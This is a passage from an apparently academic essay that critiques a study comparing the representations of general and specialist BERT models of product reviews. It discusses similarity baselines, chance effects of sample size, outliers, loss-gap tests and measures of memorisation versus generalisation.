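- *General words* appear in at least 20 reviews in every category. Examples are "cost", "mistake" and "friend".

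For the full-size models trained on the standard amount of data, the last-layer similarity on book reviews was 0.66 for domain-specific words and 0.37 for general words. It was 0.36 for all words, including many that belong to neither group. The researchers explain that general words largely determine the overall score because they are much more frequent. A general word occurred 7,696 times on average, compared with 75 times for a book-specific word.

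The low score therefore comes mostly from words such as "cost" and "friend", which are not specific to books. The general model was trained on these words in five kinds of review and the specialist in only one, so we would expect the two models to represent them differently, and the general model may well represent them better. By definition, the other four categories added at most 10 reviews containing "publishers". The two models learned that word from almost the same examples, which may be enough to explain why they represent it more similarly.

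Recent work on prediction also suggests that specialisation can be concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts of speech recorded around 16 individual children, with 100,000 words per child. On average, a model's loss was 0.77 bits per word lower on new speech from around its own child than on speech from around another child. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words missing from that model's training data, which made up only about 6 per cent of the words tested. A much simpler model, which only counts short sequences of words, gave similar results to the neural models on which children's surroundings resembled each other (a correlation of 0.91).

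Feng and Frank compared specialists with one another and measured predictions, so their percentages do not apply to similarity scores between a general model and a specialist. But if the differences between product categories are also concentrated in less common words, a score that depends mainly on common words would miss most of them. The loss on the mixture has a similar weakness because it is an average over all words, so a general model could improve on book-specific words without changing it much.

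How Zhao and colleagues split the words may also have affected the result. They applied the first step of SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions, to all the words together, and only then compared the two groups. Because general words are much more common, they had the most influence on which directions were kept. This step could therefore have discarded a direction that varied only among book-specific words before the comparison.

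### Whether larger models keep a copy of the specialist

For book-specific words, larger models had higher similarity in both the embedding layer and the last layer, given enough data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to "preserve a copy" of small, more specialised models. They say this justifies building large language models on mixed data, since a general model with enough capacity forms separate representations for each domain that resemble the specialist's. The thesis repeats this conclusion and extends it to the specialist's behaviour.

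The next table compares the last layers of the smallest and full-size models at the standard amount of data. The last row comes from the how-to guides.

| Domain | General words, 10% size | General words, 100% size | Domain-specific words, 10% size | Domain-specific words, 100% size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Clothing | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Electronics | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
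| Home and kitchen | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Films and television | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Health (WikiSum) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

At full size, the contrast between the two groups of words appears in all six domains. The effect of size on domain-specific words varies more, since similarity rose by 0.32 for clothing but not at all for electronics. Most of these figures are also too low to justify the word "copy". A general model that contained a copy of the book specialist would represent ordinary words in book reviews as the specialist does, but the score on those words is only 0.37.

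A more basic problem with the comparison across sizes is that the specialist changes along with the general model. According to Zhao's thesis, each specialist has the same architecture as the general model. The 2022 paper's examples are consistent with this, since the specialist's predictions differ between the 50 and 100 per cent sizes. So the study never compared a large general model with a small specialist. The rise from 0.55 to 0.66 for books shows that two large models resemble each other more than two small ones do, not that a general model comes closer to a given specialist as it grows. One could test that by comparing a single book specialist with general models of all five sizes, which SVCCA allows.

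There is also little sign that predictions improved as similarity rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest in their introduction that larger models might perform better because they store more domain-specific information. Between half size and full size, the last-layer similarity for book-specific words rose from 0.56 to 0.66, but the loss on the mixture fell only from 2.451 to 2.436. That average could hide an improvement on rare words, which would show only in a loss computed for those words.

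In the largest models, the scores for domain-specific words also barely change with more training data. The full-size general model had a last-layer similarity of 0.67 on book-specific words with 5,000 reviews and 0.66 with 100,000, although its loss had fallen by nearly half. The specialist also had more data, so the general model may have kept pace with it. That explanation fits clothing less well. At full size, the embedding score for clothing-specific words is 0.41 for all four amounts of data, which is lower than at any smaller size and contrary to the trend in the other categories. Since this score stays the same when the data increase twentyfold, it may depend more on how few words were compared than on what the models learned.

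Zhao and colleagues looked for the same trends in the models' behaviour. For the embedding layer, they took six words and listed the five words with the nearest vectors to each one in each model. At half size, the general model and the book specialist shared none of their five nearest words to "publishers", and the general model's list included "heirs" and "universities". At full size, the two models shared four: "editors", "publisher", "editor" and "authors". The overlap also grew for the other five words, both general and domain-specific. These lists are good evidence that the full-size models' high embedding scores are not just left over from the shared starting weights, because random weights would not place "publishers" near "editors".

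To examine the last layer, the researchers hid a word in a review and listed each model's five guesses. They report that as size increased, the two models' guesses became more alike for domain-specific words and less alike for general words. The table shows how many of the five guesses the models shared in each of the six printed examples.

| Hidden word | Type of word | Shared guesses at half size | Shared guesses at full size |
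|---|---|---|---|
| routers | Domain-specific | 1 | 2 |
| salad | Domain-specific | 4 | 1 |
| joker | Domain-specific | 2 | 1 |
| apart | General | 4 | 1 |
| worry | General | 2 | 4 |
| suggested | General | 1 | 4 |

Only the two examples in the main text, "routers" and "apart", fit the description, and the four in the appendix show the opposite. Six sentences are far too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they do not confirm the reported one. The "apart" example also shows that the general model can disagree with the specialist without being wrong. In a sentence about hopes that began to fall apart, the full-size general model's top prediction was "apart", while the book specialist's was "aside".

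## Checking the score before explaining it

CKA has a maximum of 1, but *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no established threshold for a strong score. So researchers have to find out which scores are realistic in their own study before they explain a low one. Suppose the general model scores 0.36 with a specialist in book reviews. If two such specialists scored only 0.40 with each other, the general model would resemble a specialist about as closely as another specialist does. But 0.36 would be hardly any similarity if two unrelated sets of numbers scored 0.35 on the same test.

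### The ceiling: how similar two specialists are

The first check is to train several specialists on the same book reviews from different random starting weights, then compute the score for each pair at the same layer and on the same test reviews as before. The specialists share the same design and data, so they differ only because of chance in training, and their average score serves as the ceiling. If the general model scores close to this ceiling, there is no reason to blame the mixed training data, since any two training runs would produce similar differences.

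Those differences can be large. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a code repository with a summary of results, describes an experiment on two groups of image networks. One group learned from correct labels. The other learned from a fixed set of shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. In the deeper layers, the networks with correct labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did. Someone who saw only the low similarity between the groups might have attributed it to the different labels, but two memorising networks, which had identical labels, were about as dissimilar. In the earlier layers all the comparisons gave about the same similarity, so each layer needs its own ceiling.

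The specialists used for the ceiling should also have as much in common as the two models under study. In the BERT experiment on product reviews, the general model and the specialist started from identical weights. If the ceiling came from specialists with different starting weights, the general model might score above it. The specialists here should therefore share their starting weights and differ only in things like the order of the training examples. Zhao and colleagues give no score between two book specialists, with or without shared starting weights, so we do not know how far 0.36 is from the ceiling.

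A general model may fall short of the ceiling even if it has lost nothing about books, because most of its training data are different. Li and colleagues trained pairs of models of the same design and varied how much training data they shared, repeating each comparison with 10 random seeds for images and six for text. CKA generally rose with the shared proportion in image classifiers and small language models. In another experiment, both models saw identical images, but their labels named a shape, a digit, a colour or some combination of these. CKA was higher when the two sets of labels had more in common. But on two image collections, classifiers trained on fewer classes in common were *more* similar when tested on images from the same collection.

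The general model for product reviews was trained on five times as many reviews as the book specialist, and only a fifth of its training data is shared with the specialist. To separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the reviews' subject, a researcher could train another specialist on 50,000 book reviews and compare it with the original. If their similarity were also about 0.36, the greater amount of training would be enough to explain the score.

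### The floor: how similar models are without the relevant learning

Researchers can compute several floors, which rule out different things. For the simplest, the researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that one model's vector for "ending" might be paired with the other's vector for "handles", and computes the score again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Repeating this about a hundred times gives an average and a range.

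Comparing untrained models gives a higher baseline score. Two networks with random weights have learned nothing, but their vectors still vary together to some extent because they receive the same words. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained to classify small photographs with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. Over five seeds, CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons. But the three networks' filters looked completely different, and their features were not equally useful when tested with probes. A high score in an early layer may therefore have little to do with what the models have learned.

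A general model trained only on the four product categories other than books would give a floor more relevant to stored information. It would learn ordinary English and the usual form of a product review, and some of this would make it resemble the book specialist. If the original general model scored no higher than this floor, its similarity to the specialist would be no evidence that it had learned anything specific to books. Measuring this floor requires one more training run, which the 2022 study does not include.

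Zhao and colleagues tested untrained models because similarity fell from the first layer to the last and they suspected that depth alone might be responsible. They created ten models with random weights and computed SVCCA for all 45 pairs. The score was on average 0.139 lower in the last layer than in the first, with a standard deviation of 0.001. For the trained general model and book specialist, the drop was 0.428, so they concluded that depth cannot be the only cause.

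This conclusion is reasonable, but 0.139 is about a third of 0.428, so the effect of depth may not be small. It is also unclear how much of the effect applies to the trained models, because the ten random models had different weights, whereas the trained pair started out identical. Zhao and colleagues report the gap between the layers but not the scores themselves, so the check does not provide a floor for the score of 0.36.

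### Sample size: how much similarity arises by chance

With many directions and few inputs, SVCCA will find correlations even in random numbers. Suppose that two matrices contain unrelated values from a normal (Gaussian) distribution for the same $n$ inputs. The smaller matrix has $p$ columns and the larger has $q$. We can work out the average squared correlation in four steps:

1. Each column is a list of $n$ numbers. After the researcher subtracts the mean, the numbers add up to zero, so only $n-1$ of them can vary freely. We can picture the column as an arrow in a space of $n-1$ dimensions.
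2. The weighted sums of the $q$ columns in the larger matrix fill $q$ of these dimensions.
3. An arrow from the smaller matrix points in a random direction, so each dimension accounts for an average of $1/(n-1)$ of its squared length. The $q$ dimensions together account for $q/(n-1)$. This is the squared correlation between the column and the weighted sum that predicts it best.
4. The same average applies to each of the $p$ uncorrelated directions in the smaller matrix. The mean over these directions equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

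So, as long as $q$ is no larger than $n-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2\right] = \frac{q}{n-1}$$

With 2,500 inputs, this is 0.31 for 768 dimensions, the width of the full-size BERT model, and 0.03 for 77, a tenth of that width. SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives a higher figure because each correlation lies between 0 and 1. The table shows both averages for two unrelated matrices of equal width, assuming the first step of SVCCA removes no directions. The last two columns use the formula for the distribution of these correlations in large random matrices.

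| Inputs | Mean squared correlation, 77 dimensions | Mean squared correlation, 768 dimensions | Mean correlation, 77 dimensions | Mean correlation, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Wider models and smaller samples both raise the score expected by chance. With $n$ inputs, unrelated matrices correlate perfectly once the number of dimensions reaches $n-1$. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that no score unaffected by invertible linear transformations can measure similarity meaningfully when a representation has more dimensions than there are inputs.

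### Chance and the scores for book-specific words

Chance may explain part of the rise in last-layer similarity for book-specific words in the larger BERT models, because those models are wider. Chance would also raise the scores for book-specific words more than for general words, because general words occur about a hundred times as often on average.

How much this matters depends on the number of vectors in each comparison. The test set had 2,500 reviews per category, but each occurrence of a word in a review can supply a vector. The researchers probably did use more than one vector per review, judging by the score for all words. At full size that score was 0.36, whereas unrelated data would give about 0.49 with 2,500 vectors and all 768 directions, so the comparison must have included more vectors or fewer directions.

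The total for book-specific words depends on how many there are and how often they appear in the test reviews. If there were as many book-specific words as general words, they would supply only about a hundredth as many vectors. Neither the 2022 paper nor the corresponding chapter of Zhao's thesis reports the number of vectors for either group or how many directions SVCCA retained, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to chance.

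From the smallest model to the largest, the last-layer score for book-specific words rose from 0.55 to 0.66. According to the table, the average score for unrelated data would rise from 0.11 to 0.34 over the same range of widths with 5,000 vectors, but only from 0.02 to 0.07 with 100,000. We can't subtract these figures from the reported scores, because chance adds less when two models are related. Still, chance could account for much of the increase if the scores were computed from a few thousand vectors, but little of it if they were computed from 100,000.

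Small samples could explain some of the other results. In the full-size model, the last-layer score for book-specific words hardly changed as the training data increased, whereas in the smallest model, where chance affects the score least, it fell from 0.74 to 0.43. At the standard amount of data, the highest last-layer score for domain-specific words was 0.87, for clothing, which is only slightly above the 0.83 that unrelated data would reach with 1,000 vectors.

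Sample size might also explain why the embedding score for clothing-specific words was 0.41 for every amount of training data. The embedding layer ignores context, so repeated occurrences of a word add no information, and the effective sample size is the number of *different* words. If there were about 300 different words, both full-size models would have more directions than words. SVCCA would then find about 300 perfect correlations, and if the software counted the remaining directions as zeros, the average would be near 0.4 whatever the models had learned. This is a guess, since the number of clothing-specific words is not reported either. The scores for electronics fit the chance explanation less well, because they did not rise with model size.

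Researchers could settle the question without training any new models. They would draw equal numbers of vectors from the two groups of words, recompute the scores and compare each with the score from its own shuffled data. If the book-specific words still scored higher, and the difference still grew with model size, chance would not be the explanation.

### Sample size and bias in CKA

CKA also gives unrelated data a score above zero. The two tables it compares include each input's comparison with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals raise the score even when the data are unrelated. With 2,500 inputs, linear CKA between two unrelated matrices is about 0.24 if each has 768 columns of equal variance, and about 0.03 if each has 77. In real layers, a few directions often account for most of the variance, which makes this bias smaller.

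Debiased CKA corrects this bias by leaving out the diagonals, and it averages about zero on unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2024 paper cited earlier on batch normalisation, is about this problem. Debiasing is especially important when comparing models of different widths, because the bias grows with width.

A score should also stay about the same when the researcher draws a different sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested this for image models by computing CKA on subsets of different sizes from a collection with 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, but one that depends mainly on each image's closest neighbours needed 30,000. Linear CKA was also stable across 500 samples of 10,000 images. These sample sizes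 may not apply to text, but the procedure does, and it needs no additional training.

### The choice of measure: outliers and faint directions

A few unusual inputs can determine a CKA score. Davari and colleagues proved this by comparing a set of representations with a copy in which some of the points had moved together in one direction. In the simplest case, only one point moves. As it moves farther away, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

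$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the original position of the moved point and $D$ is the effective number of directions, which is high if many directions have similar variance. With 10,000 inputs, a point of typical length and 100 effective directions, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the points are identical in the two sets.

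They also took a trained image network's last-layer representations of 10,000 photographs and moved some of them away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered sets soon fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single representation had a similar effect, although it had to move much farther.

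In a third experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as dissimilar as possible. Ordinary training doesn't aim at such results, and the researchers say that many applications may never encounter some of these changes. But outliers do occur naturally, and they cite earlier work which found that a few dominant images had caused high CKA scores between the later layers of very large networks.

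Newer measures still have this problem. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disturbed 2 per cent of the points in a set and left the rest unchanged. As the disturbance grew, CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours fell almost to zero. The paper proposes measures that use the order of similarities, not their size, which limits how far a given proportion of outliers can change the score.

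Outliers can also distort SVCCA. If one point is far enough from the rest, the direction towards it can account for 99 per cent of a model's variance, and SVCCA's first step will then discard every other direction. A simple precaution for both scores is to remove the 1 or 2 per cent of inputs with the longest vectors in either model and recompute the score. A large change means the original score mostly reflected those inputs.

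CKA can also be wrong in the opposite direction, staying high despite an important difference. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding and colleagues removed low-variance directions from representations. According to Davari and colleagues' summary, CKA did not detect the change even when probes became significantly less accurate, as we would expect from its formula.

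Researchers can test whether a measure suits their question by applying it to cases where they already know the answer. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, checks whether differences in representations correspond to differences in the models' predictions. It also constructs groups of models that should be similar within each group and different between groups, and checks whether the measure separates them. For book reviews, one group could be general models trained with books and the other general models trained without them. If the first group is not consistently closer to the book specialists, the measure is not detecting what the models learned from book reviews, and researchers can infer little about that learning from a low score.

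Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures.

### Placing a score between the floor and the ceiling

Once a researcher has a floor and a ceiling for the same layer, inputs and measure, a simple formula shows where the raw score lies between them:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

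A result of 0 means the general model's similarity to the specialist is at the floor, and 1 means it is as similar as another specialist would be. The table applies the formula to the raw score of 0.36 for books. The floors and ceilings are invented for illustration, because the 2022 study reports neither. The last column shows how the result would change if another training run raised or lowered the raw score by 0.03.

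| Illustrative case | Floor | Ceiling | Rescaled score | Range if the raw score varies by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists differ widely from one another | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Specialists are very similar, and the floor is high | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| The floor and the ceiling are close together | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

Rescaling does not make the score more sensitive to faint features, so the rescaled score is not the percentage of the specialist's information that the general model stores. If the general model is nearly as similar to a specialist as specialists are to one another, there is little to explain. If the score is low by any standard, it makes sense to ask whether the model has generalised, lacked capacity or stored the information differently. If the range used for rescaling is very narrow, ordinary variation between training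 runs could make the score look either high or low, and the researcher would need more training runs, more inputs or a different measure before trying to explain it.

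## Testing whether the general model does as well as the specialist

Zhao and colleagues propose that a low score points to generalisation if the general model performs satisfactorily on the domain. The specialist's performance provides a standard for what is satisfactory. If both models guess the same hidden words in the same new book reviews, comparing their losses shows whether the general model predicts book reviews worse than the specialist, which was trained only on them. Two specialists would also differ in loss because of chance in training, so only a larger difference matters.

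### Measuring the gap

The test takes four steps:

1. *Train several specialists* on the same book reviews, each from different random starting weights.
2. *Give every model the same test.* The researcher hides the same words in the same reviews each time. These should not be the reviews that decided when training stopped, because each model stopped where it did best on those.
3. *Compute the gap*, which is the general model's loss minus the specialists' average loss.
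4. *Compare the gap with the specialists' spread.* Suppose there are $k$ specialists with an average loss of $\bar{L}$ and a standard deviation of $s$. If their losses roughly follow a normal distribution, the loss of one more specialist should fall within this range 95 per cent of the time:

$$\bar{L}\ \pm\ t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.78 for five specialists.

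The 2022 study doesn't report the loss of any specialist, so the figures here are invented. Five specialists have losses of 2.58, 2.60, 2.61, 2.63 and 2.63. Their average is 2.61 and their standard deviation is 0.021, which gives a range of 2.55 to 2.67. The table compares two possible general models with these specialists.

| General model's loss on book reviews | Gap | Within the specialists' range? |
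|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2.81 | 0.20 | No |

If the general model's loss is 2.65, its performance is hard to distinguish from a specialist's. If its loss is 2.81, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words, compared with 14 for the specialists, and chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference. This larger gap would show that the general model does worse on book reviews, but not that it lacked capacity, because a model with enough capacity can also do worse if, for instance, training stops too early.

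The general model might also do better than the specialists, since it was trained on five times as many reviews. In that case, the distance between its representations and theirs could hardly mean that it predicts worse.

A general model can also pass too easily if the specialists' scores vary widely, because even a score far below their average can fall within their range. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would matter in practice. Training the general model several times would show whether its result was due to chance.

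### What the average loss hides

Most of the hidden words in a book review are not specific to books. Suppose one in a hundred is, and the general model's loss on these words is 3 higher than the specialists'. On average, the general model gives the right word only about a twentieth of the probability that the specialists give it. But this raises its average loss by just 0.03, well within the range in the example. A general model could therefore pass the test while storing almost no information about the vocabulary of books.

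The researcher should therefore compute both the gap and the range separately for book-specific words, using the same specialists. These words are rare, so this requires many more test reviews.

Two models with the same average score can also succeed on different items. If three networks each get two out of three pictures right, they may all miss the same picture or each miss a different one. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many networks of the same design and recorded what share of them answered each item correctly. The networks mostly succeeded and failed on the same items, both in a group of 27 that classified photographs and in a group of 100 that assigned programming languages to questions from a website for programmers. This also held when the networks learned from different random portions of the same data.

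This consistency helps when comparing a general model with specialists. If the general model fails to predict a word that all five specialists predict correctly, the failure is less likely to be due to chance than if only three of them had predicted it. A list of the words that only the general model gets wrong would also show what kind of information it lacks.

### Answers that follow from patterns and answers that a model must store

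Even when a model predicts book-specific words correctly, its success does not show how it did so. It might guess the last word of "the book didn't have a proper ending" from patterns common to all reviews. But if a reviewer writes that she cried when a certain character died, and the researcher hides the character's name, the model can't guess it from those general patterns.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes a similar distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. Anyone who understands numbers can work out that 17 is less than 252,395, so that fact is systematic. An arbitrary fact cannot be inferred from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives birthdays as an example, because no concise rule connects people to their birthdays.

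A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how often the answer was likely to appear in its training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of public figures who were likely to be mentioned often on web pages, but for only 23 per cent of those likely to be mentioned rarely, even though the question was equally simple in both cases.

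A model's output depends only on its input, its weights and any randomness in how it chooses words. If the answer is not in the input and no general pattern leads to it, a model that does better than guessing must store something about the answer in its weights. A general model that can name the characters in novels therefore stores information specific to books, even if its similarity to the specialist is low. Good performance with a low similarity score does not establish the generalisation reading, because part of that performance may come from stored facts.

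In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which books language models had memorised by asking them to fill in characters' names. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and contained one name, which they hid. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time, and one of the researchers, working only from the passages, got none right. GPT-4 named the character in 98 per cent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. BERT was close to zero on nearly every book but scored 13 per cent on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which turned out to be in its training data.

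Later work shows that a model can sometimes guess the right name in such a test without remembering the passage. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, point out that common names such as Alice appeared too often in the original passages, which made the task easier. They balanced the names and also tested the models on newly published books to estimate how often a model would be right by chance. *ANIMASK* (2026) used a similar test to check that six models had not memorised a set of stories. Some apparent signs of memory came from names that any model would be likely to guess, so the researchers replaced one story. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), models found a hidden name more often when the researchers left the other names in the passage, so those names may have been clues.

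A model can store information about a text without storing a copy of it. Srivastava and colleagues translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages in which they could find no published translation. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, still identified the book and its author 69.4 per cent of the time, although it found only 6.3 per cent of the hidden names. It can hardly have memorised these new translations, but it had stored enough about the novels to recognise many of them.

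To apply this to reviews, a researcher would choose passages in which the hidden name appears nowhere else and no other name reveals it. The researcher should leave out names that never occur in the training data, since neither model could know them. There may be many such names. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. By this method, if 4,000 out of 10,000 mentions of characters in the training reviews are of names that occur only once, about 40 per cent of the mentions in new reviews will be of names absent from the training data.

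The results for the two kinds of word can then be read together.

| Words that patterns can supply | Names that a model must store | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the specialists | As good as the specialists, and well above guessing | The general model stores specialised information, whatever its similarity score |
| As good as the specialists | Close to guessing, while the specialists do better | The general model relies on patterns, as in the generalisation reading |
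| As good as the specialists | Close to guessing for all the models | The specialists do not know the names either, so the names cannot separate the readings |
| Worse than the specialists | Any result | The general model has failed to learn something, for reasons still unknown |

The third row could plausibly apply to the BERT models, because 10,000 reviews spread over many books may mention most characters only once or twice. Book-specific words such as "publishers" do not solve this problem because, although they are rare outside book reviews, a model can often predict them from the rest of the sentence.

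### Telling memorising from generalising

A model may also have memorised an answer that it could have worked out. Comparing its performance on training reviews and new ones can reveal this, because a model that relies only on general patterns should do about equally well on both. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), researchers trained models to generate text by filling in masked characters. The losses on training text and held-out text fell together at first, then separated when the models began to copy their training text.

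This comparison works better for a large set of reviews than for a single one. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that losses on training and test items overlapped much more for ordinary text than for random strings. A low loss on one training review may therefore only mean that the review is easy to predict. A new review of a novel can also mention a character who appears in training reviews of that novel, so the researcher should hold out every review of some books as well as individual reviews of others.

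A more direct method is to compare models trained with and without the item in question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a document $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \in S]\ -\ \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \notin S]$$

where $S$ is the training set and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first term is the average for models that saw the document in training and the second is the average for models that did not.

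Retraining a model for every document would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. The models had 112 million parameters, about as many as full-size BERT. An announcement printed in capital letters had a memorisation score of 0.65, a news report about a student's suspension scored 0.28, and notices about stock options, which all followed one template, scored about 0.04.

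A low memorisation score is ambiguous in much the same way as a low similarity score. If models predict 90 per cent of a document after seeing it and 87 per cent without seeing it, its memorisation score is 0.03 because they can generalise to it. If they predict 10 per cent and 7 per cent, the score is also 0.03, but because they have barely learned the document. Zhang and colleagues could tell these cases apart by looking at the accuracies themselves. They found that the hardest documents had low memorisation scores because even the models that had seen them predicted them badly.

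For book reviews, removing one document at a time would miss any fact that appears in several reviews. A general model could learn a character's name from other reviews of the same novel, so no single review would count as memorised even though the model had stored the name. Removing every review of that novel, along with any other text that mentions the character, would avoid this problem. To test the book category as a whole, the researcher can reuse the model trained on the other four categories to provide a floor. If the original model names characters much more often than that model does, it has stored information from the book reviews.

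Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) refine this idea for individual strings of text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, they argue that a model has memorised a string only if its loss is lower than the best it could reach without training on that string. Suppose that after ten passes through the data, the loss on a string is 1.2 for a model trained on it and 1.5 for a model trained without it. The counterfactual measure counts this as memorisation. But if the second model would reach 1.1 with more training, the stricter measure does not, because the first model's loss is still higher than what is possible without training on the string. To avoid retraining for every string, Ghosh and colleagues estimate this best loss from held-out strings that occur equally often.

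One study tested 18 language models, mainly on strings generated by artificial grammars, and found that different measures of memorisation can give opposite results for the same training run. When any string with a loss below 0.2 counted as memorised, the most frequent of three strings was memorised first, but it was last by the measures that account for general learning. The study also found that models memorise some strings before they reach their best performance on new ones. In the BERT experiment, training ended when the loss on held-out reviews stopped improving, which limits memorisation but probably does not prevent it.

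*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) presents a test that needs no retraining. The test divides the probability of a phrase after its original opening by its average probability after thousands of other openings drawn from the training data. A high ratio means that the model connects the phrase with that particular passage. On 50 names and similar phrases from Wikipedia text, the ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with the result of removing each passage and retraining. In larger models, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorised were statistically common.

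However, a model can't necessarily work out a phrase just because it is common. One phrase with a low ratio was the name of Leon Jaworski, a special prosecutor. No rule of English produces that name, so a model that completes it correctly must have stored it, perhaps from many documents. The test by Tiwari and colleagues is therefore better suited to questions about copying from one passage, such as those in copyright disputes, than to whether a general model stores information about books.

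Researchers who can train new models may prefer to plant the information themselves. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) inserted excerpts from books into a model's training data between 1 and 128 times, after using a model trained without those books to filter out passages it might already have memorised. A similar experiment could add reviews of invented novels with invented characters. No model could work out the names without training on the reviews, and the researcher would know exactly how often each name appeared in the training data of the general model and the specialist.

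### Networks that memorise can look dissimilar

Low similarity can also accompany a great deal of memorising, contrary to the generalisation reading. The evidence comes from the older experiment with correct and shuffled labels that Google's code repository summarises. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes it in full.

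They trained five networks on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and five more on a single shuffled set of labels. All ten networks had the same design and reached almost zero loss on their training data. To compare them, the researchers used a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. They reported it as a distance,

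$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were the most alike, and the memorising networks were no closer to one another than to them.

The five memorising networks had all stored the same arbitrary labels almost perfectly, so their dissimilarity cannot mean that any of them lacked the information. They apparently stored it in different ways. Their output layers were very similar on the training images, for which they had all learned the same answers, but not on new images. Consistent with this, Hacohen and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights learned real data in a similar order but memorised shuffled labels in different orders.

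A general model and a book specialist might likewise both memorise characters' names, but in different ways, which would lower their similarity score. The size of this effect in language models is unknown. Shuffled labels force a network to memorise every answer, whereas book reviews contain many patterns that both models can learn, which should make them more alike.

Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of the networks, from a quarter of the standard number of filters (the units in each layer) to seven times that number, again training five networks of each size on the same images. The average distance fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to 0.28 for the widest, and networks that were closer together classified new images more accurately (a correlation of −0.96 between distance and accuracy). Wider layers can seem more alike by chance, but the researchers compared 128 filters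 from the final layer at every width. Among untrained networks, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the change came from training.

The BERT models did not become more alike with size for book reviews as a whole. The last layer's similarity was lower at full size than at any smaller size. This is compatible with the result from Morcos and colleagues, because they compared networks trained on the same data, while the general model and the specialist were trained on different data. If book specialists also become more alike as they get wider, the ceiling on similarity is higher for the full-size models than for the small ones, and the score of 0.36 is even further below that ceiling than the raw scores suggest.

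## Testing whether the information is present in another form

A general model that predicts book reviews as well as the specialist may have stored the same information and arranged it differently. Researchers can test for this in three ways, each supporting a stronger conclusion than the last. A probe shows whether the information can be read from the model's vectors. Stitching shows whether another model's layers can use those vectors. An intervention shows whether the general model itself uses the information. All three can miss facts that a model stores in its weights but does not express, so researchers have also retrained models on some facts to see whether others return.

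### Reading a property with a probe

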